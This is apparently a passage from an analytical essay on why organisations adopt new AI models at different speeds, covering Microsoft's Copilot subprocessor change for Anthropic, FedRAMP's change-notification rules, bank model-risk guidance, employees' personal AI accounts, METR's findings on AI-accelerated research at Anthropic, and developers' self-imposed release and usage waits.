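An in-place upgrade can bring in a developer that the customer has never reviewed. When Microsoft first offered Anthropic's Claude models in Copilot in September 2025, customers had to opt in and accept Anthropic's separate commercial terms. McCann (2025) reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* that Microsoft would drop this requirement in January 2026 by making Anthropic a subprocessor, a company that handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf and under its terms.

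From 7 January, Microsoft enabled Claude by default for most commercial customers, though administrators could turn it off. The University of Miami, for example, told its Copilot users to sign in as usual, open an agent called Researcher and select "Try Claude". A customer that would have needed months to approve Anthropic as a new supplier could skip most of that work because Microsoft had already done it for all its customers.

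However, the change reopened the question of where European customers' data is held. Microsoft promises to keep it within a defined European boundary, but McCann notes that this promise does not cover Anthropic's models. Microsoft left Claude off by default in the EU, the EFTA countries and the UK. Companies there could switch it on, but they first had to decide whether their data could leave the boundary.

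Microsoft's own checks also caused some delay. According to Microsoft's *Anthropic models will be available by default in Copilot experiences*, the company had expected to make Claude broadly available in Researcher by the end of January, but said on 2 February that additional validation was delaying the rollout. Government customers had different default settings or were excluded.

### Changes that reopen a government review

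The US government used to require suppliers to get permission before making significant changes to an approved cloud service. Ignyte, which sells compliance software, says these "Significant Change Requests" take three to four months, while the software trade association mentioned earlier put the wait at four to twelve months. Under those rules, upgrading an approved service could take almost as long as getting a new one approved.

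In February 2026, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* announced that suppliers would no longer need the government's permission to improve their own services. A draft of the policy, *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard*, explained that an authorisation includes the authority to make most changes in the customers' interest. Suppliers now mainly have to notify agencies, and the type of change determines when.

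| Type of change | Example | What the supplier must do |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Notify agencies within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that uses federal data in a new way, such as training on it | Notify agencies at least 30 business days before starting, and again with final plans at least 10 business days before |
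| Certification class change | Moving the whole service to a class for more sensitive data | Obtain a new assessment |

The categories in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) depend mostly on where data goes and how much of the security plan has to change, so a large jump in intelligence does not automatically move an upgrade into a stricter category. A supplier could therefore replace the model in an approved assistant with a much stronger one and tell agencies two weeks later. But altering the service's risk profile is one sign of a transformative change, so a supplier whose new model was unusually good at hacking might have to give the longer notice required for such changes.

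The waiting period is fixed at thirty business days, or about six weeks. The supplier doesn't normally need anyone's approval afterwards. FedRAMP can require advance approval only under a corrective action plan or a similar agreement. The new process becomes compulsory for existing services in January 2027, with a grace period, so some suppliers may still be using the old one.

### Retesting in banks

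Banks have long tested models before relying on them, starting with statistical models such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan. Guidance from 2011 told American banks to validate their models independently, by having people who did not build a model check its logic, data and results. It also expected banks to validate a model again after a material change. If a bank applied that rule to a chatbot, it could have to repeat the tests each time the chatbot got a new model.

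The regulators replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC, which regulates national banks, explains that the guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

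The exclusion doesn't necessarily speed up upgrades. An opinion piece in American Banker argues that it leaves banks to settle many questions about AI, especially about agents, for themselves. One bank might accept a new model in its email assistant on the day of release, while another insists on repeating all its tests. The second bank also needs a contract that lets it keep the old model while it tests. The same piece cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025. Hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021, so the growth started from a tiny base, but it may still make a bank's lawyers reluctant to skip a test.

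A bank can probably accept a better model more easily for drafting emails than for judging loan applications. If a new model ranks applicants differently, the bank has to find out why, even if the new ranking is more accurate.

### Three ways to deliver the same leap

Suppose the company with the sales assistant spent six months approving it, and then a much better model comes out. The company could get the new model in one of three ways.

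If the company's current supplier puts the model into the existing assistant, the salespeople get better drafts almost immediately. The supplier may take up to two weeks to reach every customer.

If a start-up that the company has never dealt with releases the same improvement, the company has to repeat every approval step. If that takes as long as last time, the salespeople wait six months.

The current supplier might instead sell the new model only as an agent that changes orders and issues refunds. The contract is already in place and most of the supplier check is done, but the company still has to test the agent and set rules for its write access. We assume this takes three months.

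| How the new model arrives | Wait before use |
|---|---|
| Inside the approved assistant | Up to 2 weeks |
| From an unapproved supplier | 6 months |
| As an agent with write access, from the approved supplier | 3 months |

The model is equally good in all three cases, so its quality doesn't explain the difference in waiting time. The three months are a guess, and a company that had never written rules for agents could easily need more than six.

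The company would probably choose the upgraded assistant even if the start-up's product were slightly better, which gives established suppliers a large advantage. The start-up may reach the company fastest by selling its model through a supplier the company already uses, as Anthropic did with Microsoft.

### One large leap or ten small ones

Suppose a developer could release the same total improvement in two ways. It could release nothing for nine months and then the whole improvement in month 10, or it could release a tenth of the improvement each month from month 1 to month 10. The table shows when the company would have the full improvement in use, ignoring the two weeks for rollout.

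| | One leap in month 10 | Ten steps in months 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved assistant | Month 10 | Month 10 |
| Unapproved supplier | Month 16 | Month 10, if the company applies by month 4 |
| Agent with write access | Month 13 | Month 13 or month 31, depending on how the company groups its reviews |

When an unapproved supplier improves its product in small steps, a company has a reason to start the approval process early. If the supplier makes ten monthly releases and the fourth is good enough to justify a purchase, the company can finish a six-month approval just as the tenth comes out and use it immediately. If the same improvement comes in a single release, the company has no earlier reason to start, so the whole approval process takes place after the release. A company could avoid this delay by approving several suppliers in advance, but it would have to pay for reviews of products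 it might never use.

The agent is different because each release might add a power that needs its own permission. If the company reviews the ten powers one at a time and each review takes three months, it finishes in month 31. If it instead starts each review with all the powers released since the last one began, it finishes the first power by month 4, the next three by month 7, three more by month 10 and the last three by month 13. That is no later than with the single leap, and the company would have had the first new power since month 4. This assumes that reviewing three powers together takes no longer than reviewing one.

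A sudden release therefore makes approval delays worse mainly when it comes from a supplier that customers haven't approved. The example also leaves out the supplier's other customers. If a large improvement led thousands of companies to apply to the same start-up in one month, its staff would have to answer thousands of questionnaires at once, and approval could take much longer than the six months in the example.

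### Users who need nobody's approval

Individuals can use a new model as soon as the developer releases it publicly, and so can most very small firms, where the owner decides what to buy. Costa mostly argues that organisational obstacles matter more than the model, but accepts that model quality may matter more for very small organisations with simple data and few legal obligations.

Small firms with little approval to wait for don't all adopt AI quickly. Most British firms with fewer than ten staff still didn't use it in June 2026. Small firms also account for a limited part of the economy. In the United States, firms with fewer than 20 employees employ roughly one in six private-sector workers.

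Employees of larger organisations can avoid the approval steps by using a personal account at work. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), from MIT's Project NANDA, reported that only about 40% of the companies it studied had bought an official subscription to a language model, but workers at more than 90% regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. A company counts towards the 90% even if only some of its staff did this, so the figure shows that unapproved use had reached most of these companies but doesn't measure how much work it covered.

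An unapproved assistant can replace an approved one for many small tasks. A salesperson can paste a customer's email into a personal account, ask for a reply, and get a better one on the day a better model comes out. If this avoids five minutes of writing but takes two minutes of copying and pasting, the salesperson still saves three of the five minutes. Where the employer already has a product like Copilot, a personal account may not provide a new model any sooner, since GPT-5.6 reached Copilot and ChatGPT on the same day.

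The method doesn't work for large volumes. If an agent makes 20,000 changes a week to customer orders and a person spends two minutes copying each one, the copying alone takes about 667 hours a week. A personal account also can't search the company's database or change records in it, and the security team has no log of what it did. Managers can't reorganise work around a tool they don't know their staff are using. The employee may also be breaking a promise of confidentiality to the customer.

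The first premise is wrong about much individual use and about upgrades to approved products, but much more accurate for new suppliers and for agents that need access to company systems. It is hard to know in advance how much of a large improvement's value would come from each kind of use. A model that mainly writes and reasons better could deliver a lot of its value through existing chat products, while one whose main advantage is doing long tasks alone would depend more on new permissions.

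### AI developers' own research

AI developers wait for less approval than any other customers when they adopt their own models. Anthropic's researchers can start using a new Claude model without a supplier review, a contract negotiation or a SOC 2 report. Security staff still have to decide what an agent may do on the company's computers, but they work in the same organisation as the people who built the model. Anthropic's staff can also use the model before the public can.

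This matters because AI now seems to do a substantial part of the work of improving AI. METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying research at Anthropic. It examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the main result was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace.

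METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. If the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. Growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

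Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own improved successors.) Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anthropic's researchers may already be using these internal models, which a bank or ministry can't yet begin to approve.

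Slow procurement by customers probably has almost no direct effect on AI research, but it could have an indirect one. Developers pay for chips partly with money from customers, so approvals that delay sales may also delay the next data centre. Investors can make up the shortfall, though, and Anthropic's revenue has grown very fast despite its customers' procurement and security reviews.

If faster research doubles the pace at which models improve, a company that waits six months for approval falls as far behind the frontier as it once would have in a year. This adds to the losses that delay causes when use is growing fast.

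### Limits that developers set themselves

Developers can delay access to a powerful model by restricting its release, just as customers can through their approval steps. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. These organisations were to use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

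An ordinary company would have waited those two months even if its procurement took no time. A less capable model would not have needed the restriction, so greater capability caused the delay, although people usually expect it to speed up adoption. Suppliers can't get around such a restriction by upgrading the model in a product their customers already use, because they need access to the new model first.

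Anthropic has also begun to limit its own use of new models. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research that makes future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. The fixed waiting period is much like those in procurement law, except that Anthropic imposed it on itself and could drop it.

The effect would probably be small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much such waits would delay two milestones if developers maintained them throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress.

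| Wait before a new model can help with capabilities research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. The longer wait comes from legislation Dario Amodei has proposed, and its estimate generously assumes that the legislation takes effect in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. In both rows, white-collar automation is delayed by more than one waiting period because the wait applies again to each new model.

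In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that runaway self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude models, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Lifland considers the wait useful practice but would prefer one longer than even the proposed 60 to 90 days. A cautious company may already take twice that long to approve a new supplier for drafting emails.
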